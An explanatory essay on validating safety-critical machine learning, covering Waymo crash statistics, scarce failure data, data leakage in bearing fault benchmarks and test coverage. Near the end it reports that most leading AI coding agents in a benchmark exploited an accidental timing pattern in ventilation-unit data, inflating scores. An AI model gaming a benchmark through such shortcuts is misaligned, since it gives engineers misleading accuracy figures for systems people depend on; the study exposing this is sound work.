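By the end of June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. At over 4 million miles a week, its fleet would have passed 275 million in early July. That distance took about ten years because the fleet grew far beyond its 2016 size. But Waymo drove these miles as a commercial service, so Kalra and Paddock were right that the evidence would come after release.

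Reaching 275 million miles is not enough on its own to show that the cars cause fewer deaths, because the figure applies only if no deaths occur and the system stays the same. Waymo does not yet report fatal crashes separately because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant comparison.

Less severe crashes are more common and therefore give an answer sooner. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a reply to the RAND report on a mailing list for safety engineers, pointed out that a million miles would be enough to compare crash rates. He argued that seat belts and airbags would still keep many crashes from becoming fatal. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, added that the cars would have to meet the same conditions, equally often, as the human drivers in the comparison. Waymo's figures use human drivers in the same areas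 as the benchmark:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The first row corresponds to about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. So few crashes leave the long-run average uncertain, but its upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is 7.8. If the benchmark is accurate, the true rate is therefore very unlikely to exceed a seventh of the human rate. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) also found a large difference. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less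 often than people* notes that other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate comparable rates for their fleets.

Waymo's comparison only partly meets Thomas's condition. It adjusts for where the cars drive within each city, but not for the time of day. It leaves out freeways, and the cities get almost no snow. It also combines all software releases, because splitting the miles between them would weaken the statistics. Under Littlewood's strict rule, each release would start again from zero. At 4 million miles a week, one release would have to stay in service for about 69 weeks to collect 275 million miles. For serious-injury crashes, however, 14 million miles without one would be enough to match the human benchmark, and the fleet drives that far in less than four weeks.

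Waymo decides whether to release software based on a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the risk is acceptable. It uses the crash record as a check after release.

Even this fleet has not driven enough hours to show that the brake controller meets its target. At an assumed average speed of 25 miles per hour, 271.3 million miles take about 11 million hours. If no brake had failed dangerously in that time, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about one failure in 3.6 million hours, still about 28 times the target rate.

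## What can a model learn about failures when few are on record?

Failure-free hours can support an upper limit on a brake's failure rate, but they contain no examples of failure for training a fault detector. A team has to get those examples from old service records, records of other machines, simulations, or faults it causes deliberately.

### Why failure records are scarce

Sensors on engines and other machines record large amounts of data, but few of the recordings end in a failure. Arias Chao, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021) explain in *Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Dataset under Real Flight Conditions for Prognostics and Diagnostics* that safety-critical systems rarely fail, and that operators service them so early that parts seldom reach the end of their life. Manufacturers and operators are also reluctant to publish the failures they do record, because doing so could have legal consequences.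 Abboush and colleagues report that car companies also keep test data confidential.

Even when a failure is on record, the record may show when it happened but not why. Fu, Disanayaka Mudiyanselage and colleagues (2026) write in *Prognostics of Multisensor Systems with Unknown and Unlabeled Failure Modes* that operators often replace or discard a failed unit without investigating it, to save time and money.

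Most machine histories end while the machine is still working. Statisticians call such a history censored, because it shows only that the machine lasted at least that long. According to *SurvCF(t)* (2026), a paper on maintenance predictions, counting these histories as failures biases the estimates, and so does discarding them. *Data Driven Block Replacement Scheduling* (2026) explains why leaving them out makes lifetime estimates too short. Scheduled replacement removes long-lived parts before they fail, so short-lived parts are overrepresented among recorded failures. Suppose half of all pumps would fail after 800 hours and half after 1,600, and mechanics replace every pump still working at 1,000 hours. Every recorded failure would be at 800 hours, although the average life without replacement is 1,200.

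The usual correction is the Kaplan–Meier estimator. Whenever a failure occurs, it divides the number of parts that failed by the number still in use just before. A part that mechanics remove before it fails therefore counts as a survivor until the day they remove it. For the pumps, the estimator correctly gives a 50 per cent chance of lasting beyond 800 hours. It gives no figure beyond 1,000 hours, because no pump ran longer than that.

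Replacing parts before they fail also deprives models that predict remaining life from sensor readings of information. Le and Nguyen (2026) calculate how much in *Generalization bounds and sample complexity for remaining useful life prediction*. In their theory, the information in a moment of sensor data is proportional to the square of the speed at which damage is growing. They assume that damage to bearings grows with the cube of age, so its speed grows with the square of age and the information with the fourth power. Adding this up over the first half of life gives (1/2)⁵, or 1/32, of the total. A team would therefore need at least 32 times as many half-finished histories as complete ones to estimate a bearing's condition equally well. For predicting when the bearing will fail, the exponent is seven and the factor is 128. If damage grows fastest at the start, however, the first 60 per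 cent of life can contain 96 per cent of the information. Early replacement therefore loses the most information for parts that deteriorate suddenly after a long quiet period.

A model can learn from histories that end before the machine fails. Yan, Sarabi and colleagues (2026), in *General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction*, train a model on short fragments of such histories, along with a few that reach a failure. A machine's remaining life equals one time step plus its remaining life at the next step, so the model's own estimate for the next step can be used to label the current one. The fragments that reach a failure set the scale of these estimates. With 10 per cent of the fragments from a difficult set of simulated engines, the average error was 0.24 of an engine's lifetime, compared with 0.62 when the same network could learn only from fragments that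 contained a failure. With complete histories, the new method's error was 0.20.

All these engines eventually failed, though, and Yan and colleagues drew the fragments at random. In a real fleet, mechanics tend to remove the engines that look worst, so the records that stop before failure are not a random sample, and the method does not model this.

### What scarcity does to a detector's results

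Suppose that one brake recording in 10,000 contains a fault, and that a detector is right 99 per cent of the time on both faulty and healthy recordings. Among 10,000 recordings, it will probably find the one fault, but it will also flag about 100 healthy recordings, so less than 1 per cent of flagged recordings will contain a fault. Raising the detection rate for faults from 99 to 100 per cent would barely change that share. To produce only one false alarm per fault, the detector could be wrong on only about one healthy recording in 10,000.

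A ranking by accuracy would nevertheless put a program that always answers "healthy" above this detector, by 99.99 per cent to 99.

It is also hard to measure how many faults a detector misses. Suppose the archive holds five faulty recordings that were not used in training, and the detector catches all five. A detector with a true detection rate of 55 per cent would do this 5 per cent of the time (0.55⁵), so the result shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is at least 55 per cent. The zero-failure bound uses the same arithmetic. To show a rate of at least 90 per cent with the same confidence, the detector would have to catch 29 faults out of 29, and to show 99 per cent, 299 out of 299. If one recording in 10,000 contains a fault, the team would need about three million recordings to collect 299 faulty ones, and could not use any of those 299 for training.

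### What the public data sets leave out

Because companies share so little data, researchers rely on a few public datasets. One of the most popular comes from a NASA simulation of a turbofan, the type of jet engine airliners use. *Damage Propagation Modeling for Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Simulation* describes how each simulated engine starts with a random amount of wear and then loses flow and efficiency at an exponentially growing rate. Arias Chao and colleagues note that the data cover only six snapshots of cruising flight and that the fault begins regardless of how the engine has been used. A model can learn from these data how a fault develops but not when one will start.

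Their own data set, N-CMAPSS, is more realistic. It contains 128 simulated engines with seven kinds of failure, flying under conditions recorded on a real airliner. The fan, both compressors and both turbines can all deteriorate. Each has a randomly drawn limit on the energy it can withstand, and once its flights reach that limit, slow wear turns into accelerating damage. The simulation continues until the engine's health index reaches zero.

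Henry, Dogga and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life*, list the assumptions that remain in the simulated fleet. Every engine flies until it fails, so there are no survivors or censored histories, which make up most of a real fleet's records. Every engine has at least one deteriorating part, and damage only grows. Madane, Lacaille and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Modeling of Progressive Wear in Aircraft Engines for Predictive Maintenance*, however, found that a real engine went through four periods of gradual wear, each followed by an abrupt recovery that coincided with maintenance. Because every simulated engine fails, the fleet also cannot be used to measure how often a detector would raise an alarm about an engine that never fails.

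*3W Dataset 2.0.0* (Vargas, Melo Junior and colleagues, 2025) describes a data set from the Brazilian oil company Petrobras, with 1,119 real recordings made at 42 offshore wells between 2011 and 2023. Experts labelled each recording as normal or as one of nine kinds of undesirable event. Some kinds are so rare that Petrobras added 1,089 simulated recordings and 20 that experts drew by hand. The table shows normal operation and five of the nine kinds. The last column gives the detection rate that a detector would demonstrate, with 95 per cent confidence, if it caught every real case and the cases were independent.

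| Event | Real | Simulated | Hand-drawn | Detection rate demonstrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 594 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Sudden rise in water and sediment | 4 | 114 | 10 | 47% |
| Quick restriction of the production valve | 6 | 215 | 0 | 61% |
| Rapid loss of productivity | 11 | 439 | 0 | 76% |
| Hydrate plug in the production line | 14 | 81 | 0 | 81% |
| Hydrate plug in the service line | 57 | 150 | 0 | 95% |

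Twelve years of operation produced four usable recordings of one event. But 525 of the 1,119 real recordings, or 47 per cent, contain an event of some kind. If events are much rarer in everyday production, results on this data set will greatly overstate how often an alarm is right.

### Giving the few failures more weight

When only one recording in 10,000 shows a fault, an algorithm that minimises average error can practically ignore it. Reweighting multiplies the error on each recording of a fault, in this case by 9,999, so that recordings of faults and healthy recordings count equally in total. Benamirouche, Ziou and Fass (2026) use such weights to predict refrigerator failures in *A Transferable Autologistic Model for Predicting Rare Failures in Heterogeneous Equipment*. They caution that weighting does not guarantee more precise estimates when there are few failures. They report no run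 without the weights, so it is unclear how much the weights contributed.

Reweighting also distorts the model's probabilities. If a model trained with a weight of 9,999 gives a recording a 50 per cent chance of containing a fault, the real chance is about one in 10,000, so engineers have to convert the figure before they use it.

The larger problem is that the weights add no information. If all five recorded faults happen to come from tests on cold mornings, the model may learn to treat cold as a sign of a fault, and giving those recordings more weight reinforces the mistake. Weighting also cannot help with a kind of fault that was never recorded, because there are no examples to weight.

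### Learning only from healthy machines

Recordings of healthy systems are plentiful, so a model can learn what normal behaviour looks like and flag departures from it. Madane and colleagues, from the engine maker Safran and two French universities, trained a neural network on data from engines without wear. The network generates the rotor speed and two temperatures that a healthy engine would show, given the outside temperature, altitude, speed, throttle setting and whether the engine is on. The difference between these values and the real readings, called the residual, is a measure of wear that doesn't require anyone to label faults.

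On NASA's simulated engines, the residual was nearly constant throughout a flight. On real engines it changed during the flight, so Madane and colleagues now calculate it separately for the periods before, during and after cruise. The exhaust gas temperature residual showed the four cycles of wear and recovery. This is good evidence that the method can follow gradual wear over many flights, but not that it would catch a sudden failure.

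This remedy has the best chance of reacting to a kind of fault that nobody has thought of, because it needs no examples of faults. But it can only detect a fault that changes a measured signal by more than the normal variation. A hairline crack in a brake pedal may change no signal until the pedal breaks. A healthy car in unfamiliar conditions can also look abnormal, which adds to the false alarms. Engineers still need real faults to measure how many the detector misses.

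### Borrowing failures from related machines

A new brake has no failures on record, but its predecessors may have some. In transfer learning, engineers train a model on related machines and then adapt it to the new one. Benamirouche and colleagues tested this on 27 simulated refrigerators, using 17 to train a shared model and 10 as targets. Because the refrigerators had different sensors, the input marks whether each sensor has a reading. Without these markers, a missing sensor would be indistinguishable from a reading of zero.

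A neural network compresses the recent readings into a short list of numbers, z. An autologistic formula then gives the probability of a failure within a set period:

p(t) = σ(b + β·z(t) + a₁p(t−1) + … + aᵣp(t−r)).

The function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The terms with a₁ to aᵣ feed the model's recent predictions back in, so that the probability does not jump from minute to minute. To adapt the model to one refrigerator, the algorithm refits b, β and a on that refrigerator's data, with a penalty for moving β and a away from their shared values. The adapted model therefore stays close to the shared one when the refrigerator has little data.

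The shared model predicted 36 of the targets' 59 failures, or 61 per cent. On individual refrigerators, it predicted from two out of six to five out of six. After adaptation, the model predicted 54 failures, or 91.5 per cent, and the number of false alerts fell from 24 to 13. The average warning time dropped from 133 to 101 hours.

The higher figure does not apply to a machine that has never failed, because adaptation uses the target's own failures. The paper also does not describe a split between the failures used to adapt the model and those used to test it. For a new design, the 61 per cent is the better guide, but even that may be too high, because Benamirouche and colleagues chose the alarm threshold for each refrigerator to suit its results. The data are also synthetic and include only six kinds of failure, all gradual.

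Transfer learning can provide data only on failures that a related machine has already had. It misses failures caused by new features of the design, which a validation team knows least about. One such feature is the electric motor that builds up the pressure in a brake-by-wire system.

### Replacing data with physics

If engineers know the law by which a part wears, the model does not have to learn it from data. In Le and Nguyen's theory, the number of run-to-failure records a model needs is proportional to its complexity, which measures how wide a range of patterns it can fit. They put the complexity of a transformer (a type of neural network) with 50,000 adjustable weights at 3,200. If a known wear law provides the shape of the curve, and the model only has to fit one parameter and a simple correction, the complexity falls to 23 and the model needs about 99 per cent fewer records. A linear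 model with the same 21 sensors already has a complexity of only 22, so using the wear law would not reduce the number of records it needs.

If a model uses the wrong wear law, more data cannot remove all of the resulting error. Suppose damage grows with the cube of age, but the model uses a steady rate. Its typical error then cannot fall below about 28 per cent of the average lifetime. If the model instead uses an exponential curve, which can bend in the same direction as the true one, the minimum is only about 3 per cent. When records are very scarce, even a wrong law can be better than none. For a bearing data set with six training records, the theory predicts that every wear law considered, right or wrong, beats an unconstrained model.

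Le and Nguyen's predictions agreed with published results for engines, batteries and bearings to within a factor of two or three on average, which is accurate enough for planning how much data to collect. Their theory covers only parts that wear out gradually, so it doesn't apply to software errors or to a connector that comes loose when a vehicle hits a pothole.

### Simulated and hand-drawn failures

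Simulations can produce as many failures as a team wants, but these are usually simplified. Petrobras based its simulated recordings on a model of a single well. It imitated the formation of a hydrate plug, a mass of ice-like crystals that blocks a pipe, by closing a valve at a steady rate. The simulated signals contain no noise or readings from frozen sensors, while the real recordings retain both. The experts' hand-drawn recordings cover only well-known patterns, and Vargas and colleagues acknowledge that these drawings depend on what the experts expect and how well they draw.

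A model trained on this mixture could learn to tell real recordings from simulated ones instead of learning to detect the event. All 594 normal recordings are real, whereas 439 of the 450 recordings of rapid productivity loss are simulated. A classifier could separate normal recordings from those of productivity loss almost perfectly by checking whether the signal is noisy, and would then miss the event in a real well. Testing on real recordings alone would expose the mistake, but only 11 of them show this event.

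Madane and colleagues report a similar gap for aircraft engines, where models that perform well on simulated data perform significantly worse on real data. The residual that stayed constant on NASA's simulated engines but not on real ones is an example of this gap.

A simulator also produces only the failures its developers built into it. A generator that learns from data has the same limit. Safran's network learned from healthy engines, so it can generate only healthy engines until someone adds the wear.

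### Causing faults on the bench

Engineers can inject faults on a hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) bench to collect failure data without endangering a driver or wrecking a prototype. Abboush and colleagues injected nine kinds of fault into the signals for accelerator position and engine speed on two simulated routes. These included frozen, drifting, delayed and missing values, a wrong scale, a constant offset, added noise and brief spikes.

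Abboush and colleagues also combined faults. When the accelerator signal froze while the engine-speed signal arrived late, the car could no longer accelerate properly and slowed to 18 km/h. They describe the outcome as a new pattern in the signals, so a detector that has learned the two faults separately may not recognise them together. Nine kinds of fault in each of two sensors make 81 possible pairs, of which they recorded 15.

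The campaign produced 50 recordings: 18 with one fault, 30 with two faults and two with none. Abboush and colleagues did not train a detector on them. Anyone who does will need more healthy recordings, because a detector that raised no false alarm on these two could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 78 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Because nearly all the recordings contain faults, a detector that correctly classifies 99 per cent of faulty recordings and 99 per cent of healthy ones would almost never raise a false alarm on this set. If only one recording in 10,000 were faulty, more than 99 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be false.

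The data contain only the signal faults that somebody thought to inject. This set-up does not produce errors in the control software or in the model of the car, which a validation team is also looking for.

### Failures that nobody has recorded

Some models can add a new kind of failure to their list once it has occurred. Fu and colleagues sort failed machines into groups by their sensor histories, without fixing the number of groups in advance. Their method always reserves some probability for a new group, which it adds when the data justify it. This helps only after machines have started to fail in the new way, which for a brake could be after the first accidents.

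To estimate how well a model would handle a kind of failure that is not yet on record, researchers can leave a known kind out of its training data. Henry and colleagues repeatedly trained a model on all but one of the N-CMAPSS files, then used it to predict the remaining life of the engines in the omitted file. The typical error was about 10 to 13 flights for most files, but almost 20 for engines in which only the fan deteriorated. For those engines, the estimate stayed close to its maximum as failure approached, so the model dangerously overestimated their remaining life.

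More fan failures in the training data might not have solved this. Henry and colleagues tried every combination of three sensors, and none tracked the fan's condition reliably and separately from that of other parts. The test was also mild, since the training data still included engines in which the fan deteriorated along with everything else.

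## Do reported accuracies hold for machines the model has not seen?

Published fault detectors often reach 97 per cent accuracy or more, but they are usually tested on machines that also supplied the training data. A manufacturer needs to know how well a detector will work on machines it has not seen. The best evidence comes from rolling bearings, because many teams have trained models on the same few public data sets and others have repeated the tests under stricter rules.

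### How a model can recognise the bearing instead of the fault

A rolling bearing carries a shaft on balls or rollers that run between an inner and an outer ring. If one ring has a crack, each ball that rolls over it causes a small knock. Engineers can calculate the rate of these knocks from the bearing's dimensions and the shaft's speed, then look for that rate in the vibration signal. A learned model can use anything in the signal that helps predict the label, including traits of the individual bearing. Each bearing has its own vibration signature, according to *Challenges in the Practical Application of Data-Driven Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, a thesis from McMaster University.

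Researchers usually cut each recording into short segments and divide these between a training set and a test set. In most of the public data sets, each bearing has only one label. If bearing 7 has a cracked inner ring and its segments are in both sets, a model can label its test segments correctly by recognising the bearing, without having learned anything about cracks. Such a test has data leakage, meaning that information about the test data has reached the training data.

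*Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (Vieira, Bauler and colleagues, 2025) describes two common ways that data from the same bearing ends up in both the training and test sets. A random split can put pieces of the same recording in both. A split by operating condition trains the model at some loads and tests it at another, but on the same bearings. The paper recommends splitting by bearing, so that everything recorded from one bearing goes into the same set.

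### A simulated example with a known ceiling

To show the effect, Vieira and colleagues simulated 48 bearings, half of them faulty, with 40 samples from each. Each sample has 51 numbers. Three of them depend on the fault, averaging 1.5 in faulty bearings and 0 in healthy ones. Each of the other 48 identifies one bearing, averaging 8 for that bearing and 0 for the rest. All 51 include random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

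The best way to judge a new bearing is to average the three fault numbers and call the bearing faulty if the result exceeds 0.75. This is correct with probability

Φ(1.5 × √3 / 2) ≈ 90.3 per cent,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. No model can beat this on bearings it has not seen.

On test samples from the training bearings, however, two simple models beat it. They were logistic regression, which weighs all 51 numbers at once and can therefore memorise many bearings, and a small decision tree, which makes at most three checks in a row, each on one number. Logistic regression looked better in the leaking test, but the tree was better on new bearings once the training set contained at least four bearings. A team that relied on the leaking test would have overestimated the accuracy and picked the wrong model.

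### The same model on different test sets

Researchers had already seen accuracy on real data fall from near 100 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent under stricter splits between training and test data. Wheat, Mohrenschildt and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Data Leakage in Vibration Signals Used for Bearing Fault Diagnosis*, applied six common methods to two data sets and found a large drop when they held out whole bearings. Leakage is one possible cause of the drop, but holding out bearings also leaves fewer for training, which may make the model worse.

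Vieira and colleagues ruled this out by training each model once and changing only the test set. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the model gives a random recording with a given fault a higher score than a random recording without it. Guessing gives 50 per cent. The table shows the average AUROC over all fault types for a neural network that received the frequency spectrum of each signal.

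| Data set | New bearings | Training bearings, other condition | Training recordings, later part |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Ottawa | 90.2% | 94.2% | 100% |
| Paderborn University | 61.3% | 92.3% | 100% |
| Case Western Reserve University | 64.3% | 100.0% | 100% |

In the Case Western test, each model trained on three recordings, one per type of fault, and then diagnosed the same three bearings almost perfectly at other loads. Three bearings are far too few to learn what faults have in common, and on other bearings the models were not much better than guessing.

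Leakage had less effect on the Ottawa data, probably for two reasons. Each Ottawa bearing was healthy at first and faulty later, so a model cannot determine a bearing's condition just by recognizing the bearing. Vieira and colleagues also replaced only some of the test recordings with ones that introduced leakage.

Overlapping segments make leakage worse. In *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning*, Shamim, Nuruzzaman and colleagues (2026) cut data from a run-to-failure bearing test into windows that each started one step after the last, so neighbouring windows were almost identical. When they split the windows at random between training and testing, their network identified the stage of wear correctly 99.9 per cent of the time. When they first cut the run into 44 blocks and kept each block whole in the split, accuracy averaged 30 per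 cent.

The 30 per cent is not a good estimate of accuracy on new bearings either, because all the blocks came from one run. The stages only mark how far the run had progressed, and the first covers 55 per cent of it, so always predicting the first stage would have been more accurate than using the network. Shamim and colleagues partly blame their training procedure, which stopped based only on the network's forecasts of remaining life. They also report 84 per cent accuracy on NASA's simulated engines, but their blocks there were 150 flights long and an engine lasts about 206 on average, so parts of one engine's history could still end up in both sets.

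### What models achieve on new bearings

Vieira and colleagues also measured how well models can do with a proper split, after tuning them and averaging over 100 different choices of test bearings. They compared a neural network with a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote. The forest used quantities that engineers had chosen, such as the strength of the vibration at the expected knocking rates, instead of the raw signal. The last column shows how often the better model would flag a recording without the fault if engineers set the threshold to catch 90 per cent of faults. The range reflects differences between fault types.

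| Data set | Bearings | Neural network (AUROC) | Random forest (AUROC) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa | 20 | 93.1% | 85.6% | 7–46% |
| Paderborn | 17 | 79.6% | 69.8% | 24–60% |
| Case Western | 20 | 74.5% | 85.1% | 27–42% |
| Hanoi | 33 | 76.9% | 80.5% | – |

Even a 7 per cent false-alarm rate would be far too high on a test bench where one recording in 10,000 contains a fault. The forest performed best on two of the four data sets, which suggests that known physics helps most when a model has few bearings to learn from. Vieira and colleagues suspect that neural networks became so popular in this field partly because of tests with data leakage, since large models are better at memorising.

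More training bearings improved the scores on all four data sets. For Ottawa, Vieira and colleagues varied the number from one to four per fault type and adjusted the training time so that every model processed the same number of samples. The gain therefore came from the variety of bearings, not the amount of data. The Paderborn training sets contained 880 recordings of 11 bearings and the Ottawa training sets contained 36 recordings of 12 bearings, yet the Ottawa models scored much higher. The two data sets differ in other ways too, but extra recordings of the same few bearings evidently do not make up for a lack of bearings.

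### How many published results have this problem

Vieira and colleagues cite a review of studies from 2008 to 2020. Of the 41 studies that used the Case Western data, the most popular set, 40 were open to this bias. Wheat and colleagues examined 55 papers from 2020 to 2024 and found that six split their data rigorously. Vieira and colleagues also checked 18 papers from 2025. Eight split the data at random, nine split it by operating condition, and one did not explain its split. None documented a split by bearing. Seventeen of the 18 reported results of 97 per cent or more, including five that reported 100 per cent.

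The sample of 18 is small, and only ten of the papers were drawn at random, all from one journal. But the three surveys agree, and other researchers have complained about the same problem. *Test-Training Leakage in Evaluation of Machine Learning Algorithms for Condition-Based Maintenance* (Matania, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) calls incorrect splits fairly widespread. *A Closer Look at Bearing Fault Classification Approaches* (Abburi, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2023) found no consensus on how to divide the data or which measure to report.

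The Case Western data include only two healthy bearings, which makes it difficult to keep the training and test bearings separate. Abburi and colleagues split the faulty bearings correctly but had recordings of the same two healthy bearings in both the training and test sets. Vieira and colleagues could avoid this only by training on one healthy bearing and testing on the other.

### Strong results with strict splits

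A few studies contradict this. The team that published the Paderborn data in 2016 reported 98.3 per cent accuracy, apparently with separate bearings for training and testing. Two later papers by another group also reported strong results. Vieira and colleagues followed the published instructions but could not reproduce these results.

Chen, Zeng and Barros (2026), in *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler*, had an AI coding agent rebuild three networks from that second group, including the two that Vieira and colleagues mentioned. The original papers report accuracies of 99.7 to 99.9 per cent. With one bearing of each class held out, the rebuilt versions reached 58 to 67 per cent, and all three misclassified the inner-ring fault as an outer-ring fault.

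The original results may still be correct. Chen and colleagues could not obtain the original splits, and the agent may have missed a detail that the papers left out. With so few test bearings, the choice of bearings also has a large effect on the result. In a test with three equal classes and one bearing in each, misclassifying a single bearing lowers accuracy from 100 to 67 per cent. In the 100 Paderborn splits that Vieira and colleagues tried, the AUROC had a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, so a favourable split could produce a result far above the average. The original teams could settle the question by publishing their lists of training and test bearings, along with results for many other splits.

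### Choosing a split for the brake recordings

The problem with bearing 7 could also arise on the brake bench. Suppose the team owns three prototype control units and happened to record every drifting-sensor fault on the second. A detector could then learn the second unit's electrical noise and report a drifting sensor whenever that noise appears. Splitting the recordings at random, by road grip or by vehicle load would not reveal this mistake.

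Vieira and colleagues advise matching the split to the intended use. The team should hold out whole control units if the detector will judge further units of the same design, and a whole car model if it will judge the next model. The strength of the evidence depends on the number of units, not the number of recordings. The 29 successes out of 29 needed to demonstrate a 90 per cent detection rate would have to come from 29 different held-out units, and few development teams have that many prototypes.

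### Other loads, speeds, sensors and machines

A detector can also fail because the data it receives in use differ systematically from its training data, a problem machine-learning researchers call distribution shift. Distribution shift is the main reason for the "domain specificity" that Afifi and colleagues found in six validation papers.

How much accuracy a model loses depends on what changes. *Leakage-Safe, Reproducible Benchmarking for Vibration-Based Fault Diagnosis* (Knap, Jachymczyk and Lalik, 2026) compared six kinds of change using the macro-F1 score. This score combines the share of faults found with the share of alarms that are right, gives every class equal weight, and is 1 for a perfect detector.

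| What differs in the test | Data set | Best macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Load | Case Western | 1.00 |
| Origin of the damage (wear instead of artificial damage) | Paderborn | 0.64 |
| Operating condition | Paderborn | 0.54 |
| Size of the fault | Case Western | 0.51 |
| Sampling rate | Case Western | 0.36 |
| Individual bearing | Paderborn | 0.36 |

Knap and colleagues tested a change of load on the same bearings they had used for training, keeping only the recordings separate. They conclude that a change of load is easy to cope with, but Vieira and colleagues would expect the same perfect score from a model that recognises bearings. The different loads also changed the shaft speed by less than 4 per cent. The Paderborn test of operating conditions used the training bearings too, but the shaft turned much more slowly than in training, and the score was only 0.54.

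The low score for sampling rate may be partly avoidable. The models were trained on signals with 12,000 measurements a second and tested on signals with 48,000, without conversion. At the higher rate, 2,048 measurements cover a quarter as much time, so every vibration looks four times slower. Converting the signals to a common rate, as Vieira and colleagues did, removes this difference. Other changes of sensor, such as a new mounting position, are harder to undo.

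One proposed remedy is to train a single large model on data from many machines. In *A Time-Frequency-Condition Multimodal Fusion Foundation Model for Universal Rotating-Machinery Fault Diagnosis*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) combined ten bearing data sets. They built their model around a language model and also gave it a description of each bearing's dimensions, speed and load. When they split the data randomly into training and test sets, the model was right 99.4 per cent of the time. When they held out one operating condition at a time, accuracy stayed above 80 per cent in 17 of 26 cases. Accuracy was often poor at the highest speeds and loads, which Zou and colleagues attribute to vibrations that do not occur at lower speeds. That cannot be the whole explanation, because in one data set accuracy was lower at an intermediate speed (57 per cent) than at the highest (63 per cent).

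When Zou and colleagues held out an entire data set, accuracy fell to between 20 and 63 per cent, with the model choosing among five possible answers. They point out that it was better at telling faulty bearings from healthy ones, with 63 to 91 per cent correct and an average of 73. However, about 71 per cent of the samples in their combined test set were faulty, so a program that always reported a fault would have done about as well there. The 73 per cent average therefore shows little skill.

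Training on five labelled samples per fault type and operating condition from the new machine raised the model's accuracy from 20 to 96 per cent on one data set, but accuracy on two others stayed at 60 per cent or below. Zou and colleagues drew these samples at random from the same data they then tested on, apparently without separating the bearings, so some of the improvement may come from recognising individual bearings. To repeat this improvement, a manufacturer would also need examples of each fault on the new machine, and those are scarce.

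### A new model for each machine

Chen and colleagues propose having an AI agent build a new model for each type of machine, rather than seeking one model that works everywhere. Their benchmark contains 24 public data sets on equipment ranging from bearings and batteries to trucks and oil wells. An agent gets labelled data from some machines and has two hours to write a program, which then runs on data from other machines the agent has never seen. For the few data sets without separate machines, the benchmark holds out operating conditions instead. The score is the share of a simple baseline's error that the program removes.

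The strongest agent, GPT-6 Astra, scored 43, and three other agents scored between 31 and 40. Automated model-selection software scored at most 19, and two general time-series models, adapted to each task, scored 11 and 12.5. Astra also built versions of 20 published methods, but only 6 of the 30 resulting programs beat its own design for the same data. Its advantage came from studying each machine's data. When it had to plan its design without seeing any measurements, it scored 29.5 instead of 44.2.

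A scoring rule can also make a model look much more accurate than it is. Papers on NASA's simulated engines usually count any remaining life above 125 flights as 125. Under that rule, three of four rebuilt methods had typical errors of 14 to 19 flights. When Astra built the same four methods to predict the true remaining life, the errors on the same engines were 31 to 37 flights.

A score of 43 means that more than half of the baseline's error remains, and about one in eleven of Astra's programs was worse than the baseline. The agents also exploited accidental patterns in the data. In recordings from building ventilation units, the experimenters had introduced the faults in all units on the same schedule, so the time of a measurement was enough to predict the fault, and most of the leading agents used it. Testing on held-out units did not reveal the problem because those units followed the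 same schedule. When Chen and colleagues shifted each unit's clock by a random amount, scores of up to 86 fell to about 18 or less. A brake bench whose script injects every fault 30 seconds into the run would create the same problem, which the team could prevent by varying the time.

The agents also had labelled data from other machines of the same type. Chen and colleagues did not test agents on a new type of machine with no labelled data, which is the situation a team faces when it starts work on a newly designed brake.

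## Why do tests cover so little of what a system can meet?

A detector that works on unfamiliar control units can still fail in conditions that no test included. Engineers measure how thorough their tests are by coverage, the share of a defined set that the tests exercise. The set might be the lines of a program, the neurons of a network, or the combinations of road, load and weather that a car can meet. The choice of set matters because the same ten tests can cover all of one set and almost none of another.

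### Code coverage

Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that run at least once during testing. Branch coverage also requires every "if" to go both ways. Suppose the brake controller should release the pressure at a wheel when the wheel is locking, the car is moving faster than walking pace and the speed sensor is healthy. Two tests are enough for full branch coverage: one with all three conditions true, and one with only the first false. Both would pass even if the programmer had mistakenly required only one of the last two conditions to be true, so that a broken sensor no longer stopped the controller from releasing the brake.

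A stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), would expose this mistake. The aviation standard DO-178C requires it for the most critical flight software. For each condition, the tests must show that changing it alone can change the outcome. For the mistyped program, testers would have to include a case where only one of the last two conditions is true, and the controller would then release pressure when it should not. MC/DC is also practical, because 21 tests can be enough for a decision with 20 conditions, which has about a million combinations of true and false.

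All these measures depend on the code that exists. If the programmer had forgotten the sensor check, the tests could reach 100 per cent coverage without including a broken sensor.

Code coverage measures are of little use for a neural network, because its code contains few decisions. The program performs the same multiplications and additions in the same order for every input. The network stores what it has learned in the numbers it multiplies by, so no line of code corresponds to a rule about brakes or bearings. *DeepXplore* (2017) reports that ten randomly chosen inputs were enough to run every line of code in all 15 networks it tested, which were built for tasks such as reading digits, steering a car and spotting malware. A brake-fault detector built as a neural network would probably also reach full code coverage within a few recordings, long before testers knew which faults it could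 recognise.

### Neuron coverage

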